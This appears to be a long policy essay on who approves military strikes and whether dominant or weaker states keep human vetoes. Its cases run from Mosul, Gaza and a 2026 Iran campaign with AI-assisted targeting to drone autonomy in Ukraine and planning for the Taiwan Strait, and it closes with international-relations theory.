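In 2016 a US-led coalition was helping Iraq retake Mosul from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had held the city since 2014. The coalition had complete control of the air. At first, any strike likely to kill civilians needed approval from Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, in Tampa, Florida. i360Gov reports that in April 2016 the military let the coalition's commander in Iraq, or officers below him, approve such strikes.

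Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, told Military Times (2016) that the level of approval depended on how many civilians were at risk, and that the most dangerous strikes could still go to Central Command. He said the military had been delegating authority gradually for six months. A December 2016 directive went further. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), it removed the requirement, for some coalition troops, that a "strike cell" in Baghdad clear individual strikes. Another spokesman, quoted in The Cipher Brief, said the change let the coalition commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels.

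The Americans could easily tolerate delays, but the Iraqi soldiers clearing the city house by house had much less time to wait. Their best unit, the Counter Terrorism Service, lost about 40 percent of its strength in battle. If an Islamic State machine gun pinned down an Iraqi squad, radioing Baghdad for approval kept the squad under fire longer. This is the strongest reason for the delegation. It also means that the relevant power was that of the troops fighting an entrenched enemy at close range.

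The delegation probably made strikes faster, but the public evidence consists mostly of officers' statements, not measured times. Warren said that delegating more authority let the coalition respond more rapidly, and removing a step should save some time.

Whether looser approval killed more civilians is harder to settle. The coalition counted 27 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria in January 2017, up from 12 in December, according to the Washington Times (2017). Looser approval could explain the increase, but the fighting had also become heavier, and the coalition was still assessing most of the reports. Townsend blamed the dense streets of western Mosul and an enemy that had spent two and a half years preparing its defenses. The Intercept (2018) pointed to a more aggressive approach in the administration's first year. It also found that the Pentagon denied changing its formal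 rules of engagement, even though Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had said decisions had moved down to lower commanders.

Both statements may well be true. A rule can stay the same on paper while the authority to apply it moves from a general in Florida to a colonel a few miles from the fight, who hears the soldiers calling for help but can't see the people in the basement.

Looser approval seems less decisive in the worst single case. On March 17, 2017, an American aircraft dropped one 500-pound bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a house. The building collapsed and killed more than a hundred people who were sheltering inside. According to CENTCOM, the strike request still went through a long chain even though approval authority had been delegated. Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders approved the request, an Iraqi air controller worked on it with coalition advisers, and a strike cell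 in Erbil checked the intelligence, including past reports about civilians in the area. American investigators concluded that Islamic State had put explosives in the house and that nobody involved had known about the civilians. Residents disputed the claim about explosives.

Five or six people or teams handled the request, and none of them knew that people were inside. An approver in Baghdad or Tampa probably wouldn't have known either, though a longer wait might have given a drone time to film people going in. CIVIC and InterAction (2017) found that no comprehensive public estimate separated the civilians killed by the coalition from those killed by Iraqi forces or Islamic State, so the share of deaths due to delegating approval remains a guess.

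### Israel in Gaza after October 2023

Before October 2023, Israel had an elaborate system for approving air strikes in Gaza, with military lawyers, intelligence officers and limits on the number of civilians a strike could endanger. On October 7, Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. That afternoon, according to a New York Times investigation published in December 2024, the Israeli command gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike thousands of fighters and military sites that had not previously been a priority. The order allowed each strike to endanger up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and could sometimes risk up to five.

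On October 8, 2023, an Israeli military order limited strikes to endangering a total of 500 civilians a day. The command dropped the limit two days later. Senior commanders also approved some strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than a hundred people each.

Israel was by far the stronger side, with an air force that Hamas could hardly threaten. It loosened its rules in the first hours of a war it was almost certain to win on the battlefield, although the political scientist Alexander Downes links attacks on civilians to desperation in wars that go badly. One senior Israeli officer told the newspaper that the military had believed it faced an existential threat. That belief was easier to defend in the first two or three days, when gunmen were still inside Israel and Hezbollah, a much better armed group in Lebanon, might have invaded from the north, but the looser rules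 lasted much longer.

Leaders act on the margin of safety they think they have, which can shrink in a morning even if the number of aircraft stays the same. Public anger also matters. After October 7, an Israeli commander who delayed a strike to protect civilians in Gaza got little credit for it at home.

Software made it easier to use the new permissions. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Israel had for years used AI-assisted systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to combine intelligence and recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target independently.

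If the officers are right, a staff shortage did not cause the haste. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 minutes each takes about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working eight-hour shifts could finish in about a month. Israel had just called up some 300,000 reservists, so it could easily have staffed longer reviews, but its commanders chose not to.

Israel tightened the limits somewhat in November 2023 under pressure from the United States, which supplied many of its bombs, but the rules remained far looser than before the war. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners. The deaths were politically damaging, and the military dismissed two officers within days. President Biden also told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. By then, Gaza's health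 ministry had counted more than 30,000 dead, without separating fighters from civilians.

### Iran, 2026: a thousand targets in a day

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 within 38 days in an article for the Washington Institute.

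The Maven Smart System, which the XVIII Airborne Corps also used for targeting, made this pace possible. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, now the head of Central Command, said AI had reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds. People still approved the strikes, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026: *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

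Some of the targets justified the hurry. A leader may attend a meeting for only an hour, and missiles have to be destroyed before Iran can launch them at American bases. A slower first day would probably have let Iran fire more missiles and kill more American, Israeli and Gulf troops and civilians. Surprise was also a reason to strike many places at once.

Those arguments are much weaker for the buildings on the list, which could not move. The United States also chose the day of the attack, so it could have taken as long as it needed to review fixed targets beforehand. An order for an extensive assault in the last days of February seems to have left little time, but Washington rather than Iran set that deadline.

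In July, Cooper reportedly told his superiors that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but as of late November, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. At half the actual pace, US forces would have hit the same 13,000 targets in 76 days, by mid-May. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The record so far supports him, although a slower campaign might have gone worse.

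### The school in Minab

One target on the first day was an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base in the southern town of Minab. Missiles hit an elementary school next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, estimates that at least 157 people died, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. An analyst noticed the change as early as 2019. According to a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), press reports indicate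 that the analyst recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database. The error resembles the one behind the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, although satellites had improved in the 27 years since.

The accounts disagree about what else went wrong. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relies on sources who blame people. On that account, human reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect the target was a school unless somebody compared new images with old ones, and it isn't clear that anyone asked for that. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause.

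Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials blame stale intelligence, staff cuts, and too much reliance on Maven. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. Some officers reportedly expected Maven to flag the old data, but it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Palantir later added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

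The CNN version is the most damaging to the commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that important databases did warn that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. According to these sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

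Officials told Bloomberg that the software failed to warn, while CNN's sources said that commanders ignored warnings. Both accounts could be right if the warnings were in a database but did not appear in Maven. If the approvers saw no warning, giving them more power to veto the strike would have changed nothing, and the remedy is better data. If senior commanders knew the data was old and went ahead, someone outside their chain of command with the right to stop the strike might have saved the school.

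A check would have taken little time in either case. If two analysts had each spent half an hour comparing recent images of each target on the first day's list, 1,000 targets would have taken 1,000 hours, or one week for 25 people. The school had been behind its own wall for about nine years, so a week's review would not have let any target escape. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile cut its center for protecting civilians from 40 people to nine. Current and former staff of the wider program told ProPublica that it's impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran.

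No official finding was public as of November 26. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, which Central Command then held. CNN's sources say commanders never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts study all the evidence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the November elections. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he doubted a conclusive report was possible.

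### Why some rules lasted and others didn't

A dominant military fought in each of these wars, so strength can't explain why slow approval survived in only some of them. But strength did make slow approval possible. NATO could let Chirac spare a bridge, and the White House could let a suspect in Yemen drive away, because refusing those strikes would not lose a war.

Leaders' aims mattered more than their military advantage. NATO's governments wanted to stay united and keep their own pilots alive, and both aims favored caution. In Iran, American leaders wanted to do overwhelming damage on the first day, and in Mosul they wanted the Iraqi army to keep advancing. Israel's leaders wanted to destroy Hamas quickly after the October 7 massacre. Public concern about losses could encourage either caution or the use of force. Fear of losing pilots kept NATO's aircraft at high altitude and made the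 alliance slow to escalate, while fear of another bombing at Kabul airport pushed commanders to fire.

Leaders tightened the rules mostly when a mistake did them political damage, as with the strikes on the Chinese embassy and the aid workers in Gaza. The 2013 American guidance is a partial exception because it followed years of criticism over deaths in Pakistan and Yemen rather than a single crisis. Minab killed more people than either the embassy strike or the aid worker strike. The political backlash has so far led Palantir to change its software and senators to write letters, but the Pentagon has announced no new approval rule.

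It also matters who holds the veto. The American drone rules and Israel's limits on civilian harm were orders from above, and leaders replaced them with new orders, in Israel's case in an afternoon. In these cases, the only veto that the strongest state in the war couldn't abolish belonged to an ally. Clinton could pressure Chirac or work around him, but he couldn't revoke Chirac's refusal. This is one case against several, though, and all the governments here are democracies that were fighting with American forces or American bombs. Russia's air war in Syria might look quite different.

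## What do states facing an equal or stronger enemy do?

A state that might lose its war has a better reason to drop its restraints than NATO had over Kosovo or the United States had in Yemen. Nobody has recorded how many people had to approve each strike in past wars, so researchers can't directly test whether weaker armies shorten their approval chains. But political scientists have tested the related question of whether governments under pressure start to attack civilians.

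### Long wars and attacks on civilians

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examines the causes of what Downes calls civilian victimization in interstate wars between 1816 and 2003. His book *Targeting Civilians in War* defines this as a government-sanctioned strategy that either targets noncombatants on purpose or predictably kills large numbers of them. The definition includes starvation blockades, massacres, forced relocation and the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but not violence by a few undisciplined soldiers.

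Downes coded whether each state in about 100 wars victimized civilians, then used regressions to estimate the effect of each possible cause while holding the others constant. One cause was a long, costly war of attrition, in which a government becomes desperate to win and to save its own soldiers' lives. The other was an intention to annex territory, which gives the attacker a motive to get rid of the people who live there. Kinsella (2008), in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, points out that desperation develops during the war, while the desire for territory is present from the start.

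By contrast, Downes argues that democracies could win quick wars against a much weaker enemy, as in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, without giving up their own norms. He is unsure whether they would show the same restraint against a stronger opponent. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners believed was a command center. It was sheltering Iraqi officials' families, and 200 to 300 civilians died. American officials then put Baghdad off limits, and aircraft hit few targets there for the rest of the war. The United States could largely stop bombing the enemy capital and still win within weeks.

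Three other political scientists reached similar conclusions with separate data on interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. They estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally, instead of recording a yes or no. States killed significantly more civilians when they fought wars of attrition or counterinsurgency, had expansive aims, or fought for a long time. These results held without the world wars. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer civilians than states that hadn't.

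The two datasets give different results on democracy. One showed no effect of regime type. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more in wars of attrition. Kinsella calls Downes's case for desperation decisive, which is too strong, because Downes left out states he judged unable to harm enemy civilians, and that is hard to judge objectively. Still, both studies found that attrition matters, even though they measured the outcome differently.

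Wars between near-peers tend to be long because neither side can defeat the other quickly, but a dominant state can also end up in a long war of attrition if its enemy refuses to fight in the open. Britain was far stronger than the Boer republics it fought in South Africa from 1899 to 1902. When the Boers switched to guerrilla warfare, the British moved Boer women and children into camps, where many thousands died. These studies therefore link restraint more clearly to the expected length and cost of a war than to relative power.

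They also don't measure approvals. Britain's First World War blockade, which Downes uses as his case study of desperation, went through formal government orders. British bombing policy in the Second World War was also set out in a written directive, which named the morale of German civilians as the target. Whether a government kills civilians therefore doesn't by itself show whether it followed its approval procedures.

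Some civilian deaths in war are accidental. In *Tallying Collateral Damage* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Charli Carpenter used Downes's data to make a rough estimate of deaths in wars without deliberate victimization. They rose from 17 percent of civilian war deaths between 1823 and 1900 to 59 percent after 1990. The research does test whether restraint survives pressure, and Downes's result for democracies is discouraging for anyone who would give legislators a veto. Legislators answer to the same frightened public as the government, so they may be just as desperate.

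### Ukraine automates the steering

Ukraine is a democracy at war with a country that has about four times its population and spends more than twice as much on its military. Both armies now rely heavily on first-person-view drones, small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The pilot usually needs a radio link until impact, but jammers near the target can cut it, and hills and buildings can block it when the drone drops low to attack. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defense institute, estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian drones of this type failed to reach their targets.

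Ukraine is also short of drone pilots. They take time to train, each flies one drone at a time, and Russian units hunt them. An army with fewer soldiers than its enemy therefore has good reason to want software that does part of the pilot's work.

The usual product is a terminal guidance module, a small computer that steers the drone for the last few hundred meters or more. The pilot locks onto a target on the screen, and the module flies the drone to it, even without a radio link. Ukrainian makers include NORDA Dynamics and The Fourth Law. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A crew would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her estimate isn't based on a controlled comparison, and the companies that sell the modules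 have an incentive to report high numbers. Still, if lost radio links caused most of the misses, drones that don't need a link at the end of the flight should hit much more often.

Almost all of this gain comes from automating the steering, and very little from removing the people who approve targets. Suppose a crew takes 20 minutes per flight, or three flights an hour. At a 15 percent hit rate it hits about 0.45 targets an hour, and at 75 percent it hits 2.25. If a second person then spent one minute confirming each target while the crew waited, the rate would fall to about 2.14. Some targets would get away during that minute, but the army would keep most of the gain and still have two people agree on every attack.

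People in Ukraine still make most of the important choices in drone strikes. Officers assign crews an area and often watch the live video, and a pilot chooses the vehicle or position to attack. For long-range strikes, planners choose the refinery or depot before launch. Ukraine sends more than 300 long-range drones a day into Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelensky wants to send 1,000 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). If planners sent 20 drones to each target, 1,000 drones a day would require them to review only 50 targets, which a handful of people could manage.

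Weaker states, then, have mostly moved human approval earlier. At the front, it comes only seconds earlier. A drone that locks on from a kilometer away at 100 kilometers per hour reaches its target in about 36 seconds. During that time, the crew may no longer be able to turn it away if a bus pulls up. Pilots who lost their link never had that chance either, but a drone without guidance usually crashed, while one with guidance continues to the target.

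A few systems go further. In 2023 New Scientist reported that a drone from the Ukrainian company Saker could recognize 64 types of Russian military object and had, on a small scale, attacked without a person approving each target. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal described software from another company, Swarmer, that let a few drones decide among themselves when each would strike. A person still set the target, but three people could run a mission that would otherwise take nine.

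Fiber-optic drones are the best evidence that an outmatched army can keep people in control. Each drone unrolls a thin glass fiber that carries the video and the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The pilot can see the target, and can refuse to hit it, until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The fiber adds weight, can snag, and doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, and the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. But the Guard solved its jamming problem largely by keeping the pilot connected, while fighting a stronger enemy.

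### A weaker state with a foreign veto

Ukraine, one of the states least able to withstand delays in using force, has also had to wait for approval under a system it didn't choose. Until November 2024 the United States did not let it fire American ATACMS missiles, which have a range of up to 300 kilometers, deep into Russia. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Pentagon review process had again been blocking such strikes for months. This is close to a distributed veto, because Zelensky couldn't dismiss the American officials who refused.

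Ukraine accepted the veto because it needed the missiles. It can launch its own long-range drones without anyone else's permission, but they carry much smaller warheads. A weak state that depends on a supplier may therefore have to accept a veto that a richer state would refuse, and building its own weapons is one way to avoid it.

### Russia automates too

Russia does not seem to be automating more slowly than Ukraine, though it should be if weakness caused automation. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes how the Geran, a long-range attack drone, can steer by stored pictures of the terrain, making it less dependent on satellite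 signals that Ukraine can jam. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described another Russian drone, the V2U, that searched for and chose its own targets.

Most of these accounts come from Ukrainians, who have an interest in portraying Russia as reckless but also have the wreckage as evidence. Using images to navigate is also a much smaller step than letting software choose targets. A Geran following stored images to a power station hits the target a planner selected, while a V2U searching for trucks hits whatever its software classifies as a truck.

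Russia and Ukraine automate for some of the same reasons. Russia is stronger overall, but both sides jam each other's radios and neither has a large local advantage along most of the front. Unlike Russia, however, Ukraine fights mostly on its own territory, so many of the civilians its drones might hit by mistake are Ukrainian. The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, argues that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to test and calibrate AI guidance, using civilians' videos to judge the damage. If he is right, Russia is not giving up human checks reluctantly out of weakness.

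### Can weak states afford to automate?

Until recently, one could argue that weak states would keep humans in control because they couldn't replace them. The richest military in the world developed Patriot and Aegis, which have automatic modes. Poor armies lacked the radars and programmers for such systems, so they relied on people with rifles or joysticks instead.

Cheap electronics have weakened that argument. According to Kryzhanivska, the Russian guidance systems run on widely available parts such as the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent for about $100. Any government and most rebel groups can buy these parts. Training data is harder to get. Software needs many pictures of tanks to learn to recognize one, and Ukraine has years of drone video, while a country at peace has very little.

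A cheap module also automates the easier task, since keeping a chosen truck in the middle of the picture takes far less computing than deciding whether the truck carries ammunition or refugees. A poor state that removes its pilots may therefore get weapons that steer reliably but identify targets badly, and decoys will fool them more often. Human vetoes may be most needed in the states least able to keep them.

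Weak states have long had a cheap weapon, the landmine, that detonates when someone steps on it, without anyone approving the strike. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. This fits the strength hypothesis quite well, since the countries closest to a stronger enemy gave up a restraint that Germany and France kept. But the United States, which is stronger than any of these countries, never joined the treaty. The threat changed which weapons Finland would use, but its parliament still debated the withdrawal and approved it by a large majority.

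### The largest budget and the Taiwan Strait

The United States spends nearly three times as much on its military as China does, yet it could be the weaker side in the first weeks of a war over Taiwan. Taiwan is about 130 kilometers from the Chinese coast at the narrowest point. The nearest large American air base, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is about 600 kilometers from Taiwan, and Guam is about 2,700. In 2015 RAND researchers counted 39 Chinese air bases within 800 kilometers of Taipei, compared with one or two American air bases.

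China can also aim most of its forces at this one place, while American forces must cover Europe, the Middle East and Korea as well. If the United States could bring a third of its military to the western Pacific, that share would represent about $318 billion in yearly spending, against China's $336 billion. The comparison is crude because a dollar buys more soldiers in China and the United States has allies nearby, but it shows how a threefold lead in total spending can disappear locally, even before accounting for distance.

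Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 war games for CSIS of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. Taiwan survived in most of them, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, with most of the aircraft destroyed on the ground. American forces typically ran out of their best long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week. A force with so narrow a margin has little room to fire more slowly, like the army of 110 facing 100 under Lanchester's laws.

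American plans for the Taiwan Strait rely on drones for this reason. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" of drones, which would delay an invasion for about a month while the rest of his forces arrived. Because of heavy jamming, many of these drones would have to work without a link to an operator.

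Humans might still be able to approve the drones' attacks. An invasion fleet takes weeks to assemble and hours to cross, in full view of satellites, so several people could agree in advance on an area, a period and the kinds of ship to attack. But China has practiced carrying troops on civilian ferries, and a drone that can tell a destroyer from a fishing boat may not be able to tell an ordinary ferry from one full of tanks. Before launch, approvers would have to decide whether the drones could attack ferries.

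### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the United States would create Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for drones and robots. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

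The approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces at scale "while winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more to destroy a drone than the drone costs. The stated mission covers production and adaptation but doesn't specify who approves an attack. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

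Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat a larger French army in heavy armor. Vincent notes that Hegseth left out France's eventual victory in the war. Hegseth may have chosen the name because he cares about cheap weapons beating costly ones, and Ukraine offers plenty of evidence that they can. But the name also casts the United States as the outnumbered army, which is strange because it has the world's best-funded military and has had the more expensive equipment in most of its wars. During the battle, Henry V feared a second French attack and ordered his men to kill many of their prisoners, whom custom would have protected. Downes's theory predicts such behavior from a side that thinks it is about to lose.

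### What Chinese officers write about delegating

American officials often justify speed by saying that China will hand decisions to machines, and some Chinese military writers do expect this. The Chinese military calls the next kind of war "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout planning, command and weapons. A 2017 report by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, drew attention to Chen Hanghui of a Chinese army academy, who wrote of a battlefield "singularity." He argued that human minds could no longer keep up with combat at that point, and armies would have to give machines most of the decisions.

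China's military also has its own reasons to trust machines over people. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make an operational decision. Software that recommends or makes decisions would partly make up for this lack of experience and judgment.

Other Chinese writers are wary. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, and systems that commanders could not trust or understand. Articles in the military's official newspaper have argued that AI should assist commanders while people keep the final decision. The Communist Party's control of the army also favors human decisions, because commanders share authority with political commissars,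 and a weapon that acts alone is outside the authority of both. Although several people approve decisions under this system, they all answer to the party, so it is not a distributed veto.

China's diplomatic positions are compatible with either side of the debate over human vetoes. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, so a drone with an off switch would be allowed. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither side had proposed automating it.

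Articles published by Chinese officers are weak evidence of what China would do in a war, since officers write them partly to please superiors. They do show that China has not settled whether to delegate decisions to use force, so its position is a poor reason for the United States to delegate first.

### When a strong state thinks it is weak

Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. In the late 1950s American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs showed that the United States had been ahead all along, and in September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. During those years Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, though he doubted the missile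 gap existed.

A dominant state that believes its enemy is nearly as strong will accept risks that make sense only for a state that might lose, as Israel did in Gaza after the October 7 attack. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. That might be a reasonable trade for Ukraine, which is fighting for its existence, but whether it is reasonable for the United States depends on the war.

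The danger of slow authorization is real near Taiwan, and war games support this. Officials exaggerate it when they apply the Taiwan argument everywhere. Autonomous Warfare Command will serve the whole military, and the United States also bombs Somalia, where it faces no comparable jamming and no fleet, and where a strike can usually wait a day. The military may end up using drones bought for the Taiwan Strait in Africa under the same permissions. Separate rules for each theater would prevent this, with broad advance approval for strikes on ships in the strait and a person's consent for every strike against a militia.

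The agencies that estimate threats also have an interest in finding large ones, because their budgets and promotions grow with the danger. The CSIS games varied assumptions such as whether Japan let American aircraft use its bases. At fairly low cost, the Pentagon could vary approval time in the same way, running an invasion with no approver, one, and three, and counting the ships lost in each. If adding approvers made no measurable difference, officials could no longer use China as a reason to remove one.

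## Does a large lead make a state restrain itself?

A state that can easily tolerate delay may still not want it. Israel in 2023 and the United States in 2026 both had time to review most of their targets more carefully, but their commanders chose speed. Hegemonic restraint is the opposite choice, in which a dominant state limits its own use of power. If dominance itself gives governments a reason to restrain themselves, strong states should adopt more vetoes over force, as well as being able to tolerate the delay they cause.

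### What a dominant state gains by binding itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes the "windfall" of power that a state gains by winning a major war. The state can use that power to win every later dispute, go home, or build an international order that weaker states accept. Ikenberry argues that winners have had good reasons to prefer building such an order, but must first convince other states to accept it. A weak state that ties itself to a much stronger one risks being bullied, or abandoned in the next crisis.

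So the leader offers a trade. It agrees to consult its partners and follow common rules, even when it could get more by ignoring them. In return, the partners accept its leadership, and the arrangements it prefers can outlast its lead. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States helped create the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry thinks a bigger lead makes the trade easier for both sides, because a leader far ahead can give up gains now for larger ones later, and weaker states have more to fear if it promises nothing.

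Other states have little reason to trust a leading state's promise of restraint if that state can easily break it. Ikenberry argues that institutions help because they are "sticky", or hard to abandon, especially among democracies. A US president who wanted to leave NATO, for example, would have to deal with a treaty that the Senate approved, joint headquarters full of allied officers, and a public used to the alliance. Ikenberry compares these institutions to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do with the victory. He also thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO because Western institutions made it less likely that anyone would exploit Soviet weakness.

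The postwar treaties did much less to limit American decisions to use force. NATO's founding treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack with "such action as it deems necessary." The UN Charter forbids war except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, but the United States can veto any authorization or condemnation by the Council. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Council's approval. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible.

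The United States once gave an ally a formal veto over nuclear weapons. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, when Washington wanted British help with the bomb, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. In January 1948, when the American lead was greatest and no other country had the bomb, Washington persuaded Britain to give up the veto. That was in the middle of the years Ikenberry treats as the high point of American restraint.

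### Why a sole great power may not hold back

Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism, the theory that the distribution of power among states explains most of how they behave. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that a state no other country can check follows its own internal impulses. He wrote that strong states use institutions as it suits them and bend or break laws when they choose. His example is the Bretton Woods monetary system. The United States led its design, and President Nixon upended it in 1971, when it no longer served American interests.

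Waltz also doubted that restraint would reassure anyone for long, because weaker states worry about what a dominant state will do later, and some arm or form alliances against it. Ikenberry replied to this kind of argument by pointing out that few states were trying to balance American power in the 1990s. China's military growth since then fits Waltz better, while the survival of America's alliances in Europe and Asia fits Ikenberry. But Waltz argued that NATO survived because the United States wanted to keep it. If both theories can explain why the alliance lasts, its survival doesn't favor either one. A better test is whether the leader obeys its partners when doing so hurts its own interests, and the evidence on that is mixed. The United States ignored most of the Security Council over Iraq, but it let France spare the Belgrade bridges in 1999.

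In a 2009 article on unipolarity, the condition of having only one great power, the political scientist Robert Jervis gave a reason why a dominant state might become less restrained as its lead grows. He argued that its interests and fears expand along with its power. It starts to care about distant places that an ordinary state would ignore, and it sees small threats there as intolerable because it has the means to remove them. Jervis was writing with the invasion of Iraq in mind.

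Nuno Monteiro made a related argument in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He calculated that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. In his account, a weak state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to protect it. It either gives in or arms itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack before those weapons are ready. The count depends on what one calls a war, and some of the fighting followed an attack on the United States, but it still shows that a state with a huge lead can go to war often.

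None of the four wrote about approval chains. The table shows what their arguments seem to imply for them.

| Theorist | Effect of a large lead | Implication for approval rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ikenberry | The leader can trade some freedom for other states' cooperation | Allies get a real say, and the rules outlast one president |
| Waltz | No outside power constrains the leader | Rules follow the government's wishes and change with them |
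| Jervis | The leader's interests and fears expand | Rules loosen after a shock, even a small one |
| Monteiro | The leader fights weak, isolated states more often | The leader applies its rules often, in wars it could win slowly |

The American rules for drone strikes changed with every new president after 2013, which fits Waltz's argument. Jervis helps explain the hurried strike in Kabul in 2021, although the airport really was in danger. Kosovo fits Ikenberry's argument, but the restraint he describes appears in this record only where the United States was fighting alongside allies whose cooperation it needed. Because his argument is about relations among partners, it gives little reason to expect slower strikes on other countries, such as Yemen or Iran.

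### A race to build something dangerous

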